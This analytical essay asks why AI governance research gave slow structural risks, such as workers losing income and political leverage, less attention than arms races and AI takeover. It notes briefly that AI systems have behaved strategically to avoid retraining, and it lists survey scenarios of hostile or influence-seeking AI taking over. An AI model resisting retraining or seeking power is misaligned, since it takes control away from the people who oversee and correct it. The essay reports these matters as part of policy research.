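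However, the survey excludes much of slow structural risk because it leaves out any danger that could arise in essentially the same way from a single AI system. An insurer can replace its clerks with one system, and a government can lose its revenue from wages without any two AI systems interacting. The survey's overview of risks and implications includes inequality linked to AI agents and the difficulty of holding anyone accountable, but not job loss or the loss of political influence. Hammond and colleagues say that they took a mainly technical perspective because of their expertise, and that this perspective is limited.

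Few people work on even the broader technical questions. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, an annual catalogue of the field, has a section called *Multi-agent first* with six research agendas and 62 papers, some of which may appear more than once. The agenda closest to slow structural risk is *Aligning what?*, which treats markets, cultures and institutions that use AI as things that people might align. It lists 13 papers, mostly about the theory of agents and cooperation, and an estimated 5 to 10 full-time researchers. That estimate is rough, because the reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry, but even 20 researchers would be about 2% of the 1,000 people who work on alignment and control by 80,000 Hours' estimate.

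Official research priorities have moved only partway toward structural risk. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026*, published in July 2026, has a chapter on societal resilience that covers monitoring the AI ecosystem, responding to incidents, and building infrastructure and institutions for AI agents. These measures would help a society notice and survive failures, but a tax base can shrink or a labour movement can weaken without any failure or incident.

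### Economists on wages and power

Economists were better equipped to study the first step, from automation to lower wages. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (2017), Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz asked when technical progress leaves workers worse off. Inequality can rise because innovators keep large profits, or because an invention reduces demand for some people's labour. In principle the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead, but redistribution is costly and may not happen. Korinek and Stiglitz also considered machines more intelligent than people, which might compete with humans for scarce resources until human wages no longer covered the cost of living. They wrote much more about how a government could help workers than about why it would still want to.

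*Harms of AI* (Acemoglu, 2021) went further, warning that without regulation AI could automate too much work, push down wages, increase inequality and damage political debate. Acemoglu wrote the essay for the Oxford handbook that opens with Dafoe's chapter, so governance researchers had easy access to the argument. He blamed these harms on how companies and governments were using and developing AI, which gave them power "against workers and citizens", and did not think they were inherent in the technology.

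The essay also connects automation with democracy, covering the full argument from lost work to lost political power. It draws on Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, which Garfinkel used in the same year, that elites share power partly because they need ordinary people's cooperation. Workers have less leverage when employers no longer need them. Acemoglu acknowledged that there was no conclusive evidence that the harms he described were imminent or large, and the argument about democracy is one part of a wide-ranging essay.

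His remedy also fits the problem better than income support. He wanted governments to use regulation and policy to redirect AI research, and thought that promoting competition between companies might not be enough. If developers built tools that made workers more productive instead of replacing them, employers and governments would still need those workers. A monthly payment would protect workers' income but not the influence they have from being needed.

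Acemoglu later emphasised a different connection between prosperity and democracy. According to Fortune (2026), his new book describes shared prosperity as the promise that held liberal democracy together. On this account, citizens lose faith in democracy when it stops improving their lives. Garfinkel and Kulveit worried instead that governments would lose interest in citizens whose work they no longer needed.

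Other economists study political effects of AI that don't work through wages. *AI and Social Media* models how online platforms use AI to recommend content and target advertisements. In the model, recommendations that maximise engagement show people fewer opposing views, so voters become more polarised, and then parties do too. This is also a slow structural risk, but it could happen even if everyone had a job.

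*A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) lists nine "grand challenges", including income distribution and decision-making power. It names both subjects, but as separate challenges, so an economist could study either without asking how a loss of income leads to a loss of power. The same three economists edited *The Economics of Transformative AI*, a volume of sixteen studies that covers both labour displacement and the concentration of power, so economists have begun to study these subjects as well as list them.

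Korinek also addresses the shrinking tax base in an essay with Lee Lockwood for *The Digitalist Papers*, a collection from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab. According to McCourt's announcement of the volume, they argue that governments should preserve their ability to raise money so that they can respond to labour displacement and keep essential services running. But as the earlier tax example showed, a government can solve its revenue problem and still have less reason to listen to its workers.

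### Power in the workplace and in the industry

The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include large technology companies, tried to influence employers and developers. Its *Guidelines for AI and Shared Prosperity* (2023) help organisations judge whether an AI system is likely to improve or worsen people's jobs, and encourage them to involve workers in decisions about it. This goes beyond wages, because having a say over the tools they use gives workers some power at work. However, the guidelines are voluntary and don't extend beyond the workplace. An insurer could still replace its clerks with a new system even after carefully consulting them about it.

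The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry, starts its analysis with the power of AI companies. In *2023 Landscape*, Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West argued that a few companies dominate AI because they control data and computing capacity, and because politicians treat them as national assets in the rivalry with China. AI Now has also studied how employers use software to monitor and manage workers. It wants governments to use competition law and other measures to confront the companies, and its 2025 report, *Artificial Power*, continues the argument.

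AI Now covers the concentration of power much more directly than most governance researchers did. Its main concern is that companies control what everyone else depends on. Another cause of gradual disempowerment is that companies and governments stop depending on everyone else, and breaking up the largest developers would do little about that. Acemoglu's doubt that competition would be enough also applies here.

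### What the labour share can and can't show

In the third quarter of 2026, American employees received roughly half of gross domestic income in pay and benefits. This share has declined since about 1970. It is lower than the roughly 60% that Kulveit and colleagues cite for labour, partly because it excludes what self-employed people earn from their own work.

A low labor share of income during an AI boom isn't by itself evidence that AI is replacing workers, because the share began falling decades before companies could buy language models. Economists have variously blamed foreign competition, weaker unions, older kinds of automation and the growth of dominant companies, and all of these could still be contributing.

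Workers' share of national income can also fall while they become better off. Suppose a country's total income rises from 100 to 104 in a year, and the amount employees receive rises from 50 to 51.5. Perhaps no employee has lost a job, but their share has dropped from 50% to 49.5% because profits and other income grew faster.

AI could lower employees' share of gross domestic income even without replacing anyone. That income includes an allowance for equipment that wears out or becomes obsolete, and the chips in data centres lose their value within a few years. When companies spend heavily on such equipment, the allowance grows and employees' share shrinks. AI would then be one cause of the decline, but the decline would be weak evidence that employers need people less.

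To separate these explanations, researchers would need to check whether pay and employment fell further in companies or industries that adopted AI early than in similar ones that did not. Even a clear result would establish only the first step towards disempowerment, because people with a smaller share of income can still vote, organise and strike. Economists can follow the labour share every quarter, but no comparable statistic measures how much a government depends on its citizens.

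### The view that people will keep control

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that people will lose control of AI, a prospect that worries many AI researchers. Their view makes the gap in research look smaller. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compared AI to electricity and the internet. They expected it to change the economy over decades, because organisations take a long time to adopt a technology, adapt their work to it and satisfy regulators. They also expected people to remain in charge, and more and more jobs to consist of directing and supervising AI systems. If they are right, employers will continue to need people, who will keep much of the influence that comes from being needed.

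Narayanan and Kapoor thought that slow risks such as inequality, concentrated power and damage to democracy become more important if AI is a normal technology, because sudden catastrophes become less likely. They would therefore support much of the research that governance researchers neglected, but would disagree that this research concerns a possible end to human control.

Rapid progress in AI since then doesn't by itself refute them, because they distinguished progress in AI methods from the slower adoption of those methods by organisations. Their main policy recommendation was resilience, meaning that societies should prepare to withstand and recover from harms caused by AI.

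Slow adoption is a weaker answer to gradual disempowerment than to a sudden takeover. It gives governments more time to respond, but the tax base in the earlier example shrank over twenty years, which fits the pace Narayanan and Kapoor expected. Their prediction about jobs matters more, and it depends on how many people will be employed to supervise AI. Suppose an insurer replaces 5,000 clerks with AI systems and keeps 50 of the clerks to oversee them. People would still control the company's decisions, but the other 4,950 would have no more leverage over it than if the machines ran everything.

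## Why did slow structural risks get less attention?

AI governance researchers studied arms races far more than the slow loss of human influence. There are six plausible explanations, and each implies a prediction that can be compared with the evidence.

| Possible reason | What one would expect to find |
|---|---|
| Researchers thought slow risks unlikely | They gave slow scenarios lower probabilities than war or a takeover |
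| Slow risks gave policymakers nothing to act on | Policymakers also neglected other cumulative harms with no clear culprit |
| Funders preferred other work | Grants went elsewhere, and work on slow risks grew once money arrived |
| Governments wanted help with security and frontier models | The imbalance appeared or grew after ChatGPT's release in late 2022 |
| Researchers expected advanced AI soon | Interest in slow risks fell as forecasts shortened |
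| Few economists or historians joined the field | Work on slow risks appeared where they did join |

### How likely researchers thought the danger was

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, collected some of the best evidence on what researchers believed early in the period. In August 2020 they sent questions to 135 AI safety and governance researchers, some independent and others at organisations such as the Future of Humanity Institute, CSET, MIRI and Open Philanthropy. They received 75 replies. Respondents had to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and then estimate the chance that each of these scenarios was responsible:

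- A single hostile AI system quickly becomes capable of taking over the world.
- Developers accidentally train many AI systems to seek influence, and people become extinct or permanently lose all influence over the future.
- AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and people permanently lose some influence over the future.
- AI helps to bring about a catastrophic war between humans.
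- Someone deliberately misuses AI.

The median estimate for each of the five was between 10% and 12.5%. "Other scenarios" had a median of 20%.

The scenario about easy-to-measure goals comes from the first half of Christiano's *What Failure Looks Like* and is the closest to a slow loss of human influence. War is the closest to strategic structural risk. The two scenarios had about the same median score, so the slow one doesn't seem to have been neglected because researchers thought it unlikely. General optimism or pessimism about AI can't explain the difference in attention either, because it applies equally to both scenarios. A researcher who put the overall chance of catastrophe at 20%, and gave 12% of that to each scenario, would give each a 2.4% chance of happening.

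The survey also shows that attention did not follow probability. Clarke and colleagues observed that the hostile superintelligence scenario had received far more scrutiny than the others, although respondents did not rate it much more likely. Most respondents (69%) had lowered their estimate of its likelihood since entering the field.

Respondents disagreed widely, which these figures don't show. For every scenario, at least one respondent gave a probability of 70% or more, and 89% of respondents gave at least two scenarios 10% or less. Their median confidence in their own answers was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. Clarke and colleagues advised readers to treat the results only as signposts. They also published no separate results for governance researchers, who may have differed from the technical ones.

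A bigger limitation is that none of the five scenarios describes AI systems that serve their owners well while most other people lose their influence. Respondents who feared this could only have put it under "other scenarios", and only if they considered it an existential catastrophe. The survey therefore can't rule out that researchers thought this outcome unlikely. Some may also have thought the easy-to-measure scenario likely but expected alignment research to deal with it, as Christiano did with Critch's story.

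Later evidence is consistent with the medians. In the 2025 survey of 272 experts, power centralisation was the respondents' biggest worry after cyberattacks and weapons. Low probability is therefore a poor explanation for the neglect of slow risks in general, though it may explain why some individuals ignored them.

### Whether policymakers had anything to act on

Hung and colleagues argue that federal documents contain so little about slow harms partly because these harms are indirect and cumulative, and no one is clearly responsible for them. Another reason they give is that many social and economic risks are disputes about values and about who should get what, so the people involved struggle to agree. Privacy and security, by contrast, fit categories that regulators already use. A regulator can identify a company that leaks customers' records, establish what it did and fine it. But if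 5,000 employers each replace a few clerks, it would be hard for a regulator to say which of them had weakened workers' political influence.

Other risks in the same data allow a rough check. Discrimination by AI systems is also a dispute about values, yet 37 of the 87 documents that mention it include detailed measures, so political disagreement doesn't by itself prevent detailed policy. Discrimination can have an identifiable culprit, such as a bank whose software refuses someone a loan, and anti-discrimination law already exists. But an identifiable culprit isn't always enough. Data centres have owners and electricity meters, yet only two documents cover environmental harm well. The archive mostly leaves out general environmental laws, which may explain part of that low count.

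Hung and colleagues also mention less worrying reasons for thin coverage, such as officials wanting to avoid duplicating existing rules or knowing the limits of their own expertise. These reasons apply less well to researchers, whose job includes finding things for policymakers to do. Compute became a practical policy tool partly because researchers spent years working out how governments could use it. Tax, competition and labour law are much older tools, and governments already employ people to use them. A researcher in 2019 could have asked how each would work in an economy where few people earned wages.

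The lack of an obvious way to reduce slow structural risks probably discouraged some people, particularly those who wanted quick results, but it doesn't explain why so few tried to find one.

### What funders paid for

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, was the most important funder of the narrow field. In 2020, Muehlhauser explained in *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far* that the funder wanted to improve the outcome of "transformative AI", software that would affect the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did, and especially to reduce the risk of catastrophe. This aim did not exclude slow risks, since the industrial revolution changed who had power as well as what people could make.

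The success Muehlhauser cited as an inspiration was a security programme. In 1991 two American foundations funded a task force on the Soviet Union's nuclear weapons. Its researchers briefed Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, who introduced a bill to help former Soviet states secure and dismantle their arsenals. By 2013 the resulting programme had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads. A small group of experts had found a specific hazard and persuaded a few powerful people to deal with it. It's hard to imagine a similar briefing about office workers' declining political influence, because two senators couldn't remove that danger with one programme.

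Muehlhauser also explained that the funder avoided many policy goals because it often could not tell whether achieving them would do good or harm, a problem Muehlhauser calls "sign uncertainty". In one example, a $1 million grant has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and a 60% chance of doing nothing. On average it produces 40 units, at $25,000 each. If the 60% is instead split into a 30% chance of doing nothing and a 30% chance of doing 100 units of harm, the average falls to 10 units, at $100,000 each. A funder with a fixed standard for cost-effectiveness might then reject the grant.

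A tax on automation could help or harm, since it might protect workers or drive AI companies to countries with weaker rules. But Muehlhauser's own examples of this "sign uncertainty" were tighter AI regulation and faster AI development. The funder still supported work on regulation later, after years of paying for research that could reduce the uncertainty. Work on slow risks could have followed the same order, with research first and policy later.

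Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) stated its later priorities more explicitly. *Announcing Open Philanthropy's AI Governance and Policy RFP* invited proposals to reduce catastrophic risks from advanced AI in six areas: technical governance, policy development, frontier companies' policies, international governance, law, and strategic analysis. The funder's description of the call lists model evaluations, incident reporting, and outside audits as examples of company policies. Someone could have proposed a study of how democracy would fare if AI replaced human workers under strategic analysis, but the list gave them little reason to think the funder wanted one.

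*Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* (Berger and Oehlsen, 2025) listed three kinds of danger that particularly concerned the funder: extreme misuse, loss of control over AI agents, and rapid changes that strain institutions and could lead to war. The last is a strategic structural risk. Slow risks came up only in passing, as in a remark that people may hand over critical decisions faster than they can safely manage. Berger and Oehlsen also said they were usually sceptical of regulation that wouldn't reduce the worst risks, and often found proposals aimed at smaller harms too restrictive.

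Individual grants fit these priorities. Open Philanthropy gave RAND $6 million to spend at the discretion of its president, Jason Matheny, who had been CSET's first director. He put the money into RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center. Open Philanthropy also gave Pivotal Research about $870,000 for fellowships that guide students researching global catastrophic risks. These are only examples, and there seems to be no published breakdown of the funder's grants by type of risk.

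Funders did not dictate what researchers studied. Berger and Oehlsen say that the early grants gave recipients a lot of freedom, and that the funder supported many people who disagreed about which dangers mattered. GovAI researchers wrote about democracy and the windfall clause in those years, so they could evidently spend some time on slow risks, but they could not easily build a whole programme on those risks without a funder who wanted one.

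Funders' priorities have since begun to change. In June 2026, Coefficient Giving acknowledged in *Global Health and Wellbeing in an Era of Transformative AI* that the vast majority of its work on health, science and economic growth was not focused on the possibility of transformative AI. It invited proposals on subjects such as helping poorer countries withstand labour-market disruption. According to Arizona State University's notice about the call, *Funding Opportunity* (2026), the funder expected to spend $10–30 million, less than the $55 million that Open Philanthropy gave CSET in a single grant in 2019. The new money is mainly for health and living standards, so it may do more for people's incomes than for their political influence.

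*EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* announced another source of funding, whose main focus includes "post-AGI governance". Both initiatives came after *Gradual Disempowerment* had drawn attention to the subject, so here researchers seem to have taken it up first, and at least some funders followed.

### What governments wanted

Governments became much more interested in AI after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. According to Berger and Oehlsen, governments began to prioritise competitiveness and access to chips, especially in the United States and China. British and European officials suddenly wanted governance researchers' help. A small organisation that spends a year on such requests has less time for work that no ministry has asked for.

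Governments' requests explain much of the growth in work on frontier regulation, but not why the imbalance arose. Researchers had modelled AI races since 2013, Dafoe had singled out international security in 2018, and CSET opened in 2019. The requests also depended partly on what researchers had told governments to worry about, and funders had paid for much of that advice. The same happened with the 1991 task force, when senators wrote their law after experts had alarmed them.

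Governments also showed some interest in AI's effect on jobs. Korinek, for example, advised US senators. The British safety summit led to a permanent institute whose staff needed research on model testing, but nothing comparable seems to have followed the senators' meeting. Continuing demand for research probably influenced the field more than the initial request did.

### Whether short timelines made slow harms seem less urgent

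People who expect superintelligence within a few years have a reason to set aside problems that unfold over twenty years. Some striking recent forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) started from an estimate by the evaluator METR that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of help from AI. They calculated that help from AI had by itself made progress 1.7 times as fast. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November 2026.

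They all now expect that in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down, a company will be able to replace all its human researchers with AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. They want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Someone who accepts these forecasts and expects the systems to be misaligned has good reason to work on the pause before slower problems such as the tax base.

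However, fast progress could also speed up the slow harms. In the earlier example, wages fell from 60 to 20 over twenty years, a period with five American presidential elections. If AI could do all office work by 2028, the same fall might take four years, giving voters one presidential election in which to respond. Laws also take time. Hung and colleagues found that one American act with a provision on AI took 664 days to go from proposal to enactment. At that pace, a bill introduced on 10 November 2026, the day of the new forecasts, would become law in September 2028.

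This reply assumes that employers adopt AI quickly once it can do the work. *AI as Normal Technology* gives reasons to doubt that. In many uses where errors are dangerous, organisations still rely on simple statistical models, decades after researchers developed better methods. Their caution can be justified. One hospital tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. Clerical mistakes are usually less dangerous and easier to correct, so insurers may move faster than hospitals.

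The loss of influence may still take about twenty years if adoption is slow, but governments need answers soon if adoption is fast. Expecting advanced AI soon justifies ignoring slow risks only if a catastrophe or a pause would come first, or if advanced AI would solve the political problem for everyone.

The historical evidence also suggests that short timelines weren't the main reason. In 2016, Open Philanthropy estimated at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years, so its staff could easily have expected decades in which slow harms might develop. Dafoe's agenda also left plenty of room for a slow transition. Yet the field already favoured rivalry as a topic. Interest in gradual disempowerment then grew in 2025 and 2026, while many forecasts were getting shorter. Short timelines probably influenced people such as Barnett and Scher, but they don't explain the field's original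 focus on rivalry.

### Who joined the field

Several social scientists joined the field, as Dafoe and Zwetsloot had hoped. Most of those who became prominent in the early work studied international relations or security, so rivalry between states was a familiar subject. Specialists in welfare states or labour history might have chosen other subjects. Few of them seem to have joined, though nobody appears to have counted the field's members by discipline.

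Economists such as Korinek did work on slow risks, but they mostly wrote about income, so hiring more economists might not have produced much research on political power. *Gradual Disempowerment* also shows that the missing disciplines were not essential for starting the work, since several of its authors came from machine learning. Those disciplines would matter more for testing its claims, such as whether governments that needed fewer soldiers gave people fewer rights.

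Recruitment was difficult for everyone. Muehlhauser noted in 2020 that relatively few people in AI governance shared the funder's focus on transformative AI, which was understandable because the subject was speculative and lay beyond most organisations' planning horizons. An academic historian who studied it would have risked spending years on work that colleagues did not recognise as history.

### Which explanations the evidence can separate

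The 2020 survey and the order of events weaken three of the six explanations. In the survey, researchers gave a slow scenario about the same probability as war. They were already paying more attention to rivalry before governments rushed to ask for advice and before most forecast timelines became very short. The demand for advice and the shorter timelines may still have kept the imbalance going.

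The lack of a policy lever, the preferences of funders and the shortage of economists and historians are much harder to tell apart, because each could cause the others. Suppose a funder pays for a centre on technology and security. The centre hires security specialists, who write proposals that defence officials can use, and the funder renews the grant because the officials are interested. After ten years there are plenty of security experts with practical ideas, and hardly anyone who can propose a good project on democracy in an economy without workers. Published papers and grants would look much the same whichever step came first.

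Rejected grant applications would be better evidence. If funders turned down many strong proposals on slow risks, their preferences were an important obstacle. If they received almost none, the shortage of people or methods mattered more. The proposals that Coefficient Giving received by its August 2026 deadline could partly test this, but mostly for research on health and income.

### The case for the field's priorities

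Giving slow structural risks less attention may have been a good use of a small field's time, even if it happened partly by accident. A nuclear war or a takeover by AI could kill billions of people and would leave no opportunity to repair democracy afterwards. Some evidence also suggests these dangers are close. Berger and Oehlsen point out that AI systems have already behaved strategically to avoid retraining, and that in February 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic said their models were approaching risk thresholds for help with biological weapons. There is no equally direct sign that governments are neglecting citizens because AI has made them less necessary.

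A few dozen researchers also had a realistic chance of reducing these dangers, because so few companies built the most advanced models or the chips for them. By contrast, millions of employers will decide whether to replace staff, and large ministries and economics departments already deal with jobs and taxes. Berger and Oehlsen add that philanthropy should go where markets fail, and that companies have comparatively weak commercial reasons to invest in AI safety.

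Work on chips and regulation can help with slow risks too. A government that knows where the largest data centres are could tax them more easily. A regulator with expert staff and the power to demand information from developers could later ask about jobs as well as bioweapons. An agreement to slow AI development would give institutions more time to adapt.

This is a strong argument for putting most of the effort into rivalry and loss of control, but a weaker one for putting almost none into slow risks, because the first few researchers on a neglected subject can often learn more than the next few on a crowded one. Markets also fail to protect human influence, since no company profits from keeping voters powerful. Even if a government can tax data centres, it may not want to spend the money on its citizens.

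Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) challenge the priorities more directly in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They agree that AI is transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but think slow organisational change will limit its effects. They want a broad set of defences in which alignment is only one part, and call societal resilience "the most neglected component today". They also announced a research organisation called STABL.

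Kapoor and colleagues criticise people who assume that superintelligence will remove every institutional obstacle. They argue that some of the AI industry's strongest critics make the same assumption and so rely mainly on slowing the technology down. They also criticise people who treat existing institutions as fixed and try to make AI fit them. In medicine, for instance, slow clinical trials may limit what AI can achieve, but Kapoor and colleagues want researchers to also ask how regulators could make trials faster.

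They also question how soon AI will automate research. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones, and report that expert reviewers firmly rejected papers written by leading AI agents. If they are right, institutions have more time to adapt, and research on how to adapt is more likely to be useful. If the AI Futures Project is right, institutions have hardly any time, and most of the years in which governance researchers could have prepared them have passed.

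Whether resilience is the most neglected defence depends on what the word covers. In 2024, GovAI researchers argued in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that controlling what models can do would not be enough. The OpenAI Foundation says in *Resilience in the age of AI* that it is finalising more than $130 million in resilience grants, several times the maximum Coefficient Giving planned to spend through its 2026 call. But a society can get better at stopping epidemics and cyberattacks without giving its workers more influence.

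Kapoor and colleagues plan to study labour market disruption and ways to revitalise institutions, which is closer to the missing research. But their approach would conflict with some of the proposed remedies. They object to protecting existing jobs and procedures for their own sake, such as by banning AI from giving legal advice, while Kulveit and colleagues would consider limits on AI that make some services slower or more expensive if those limits kept institutions dependent on people for a while longer.
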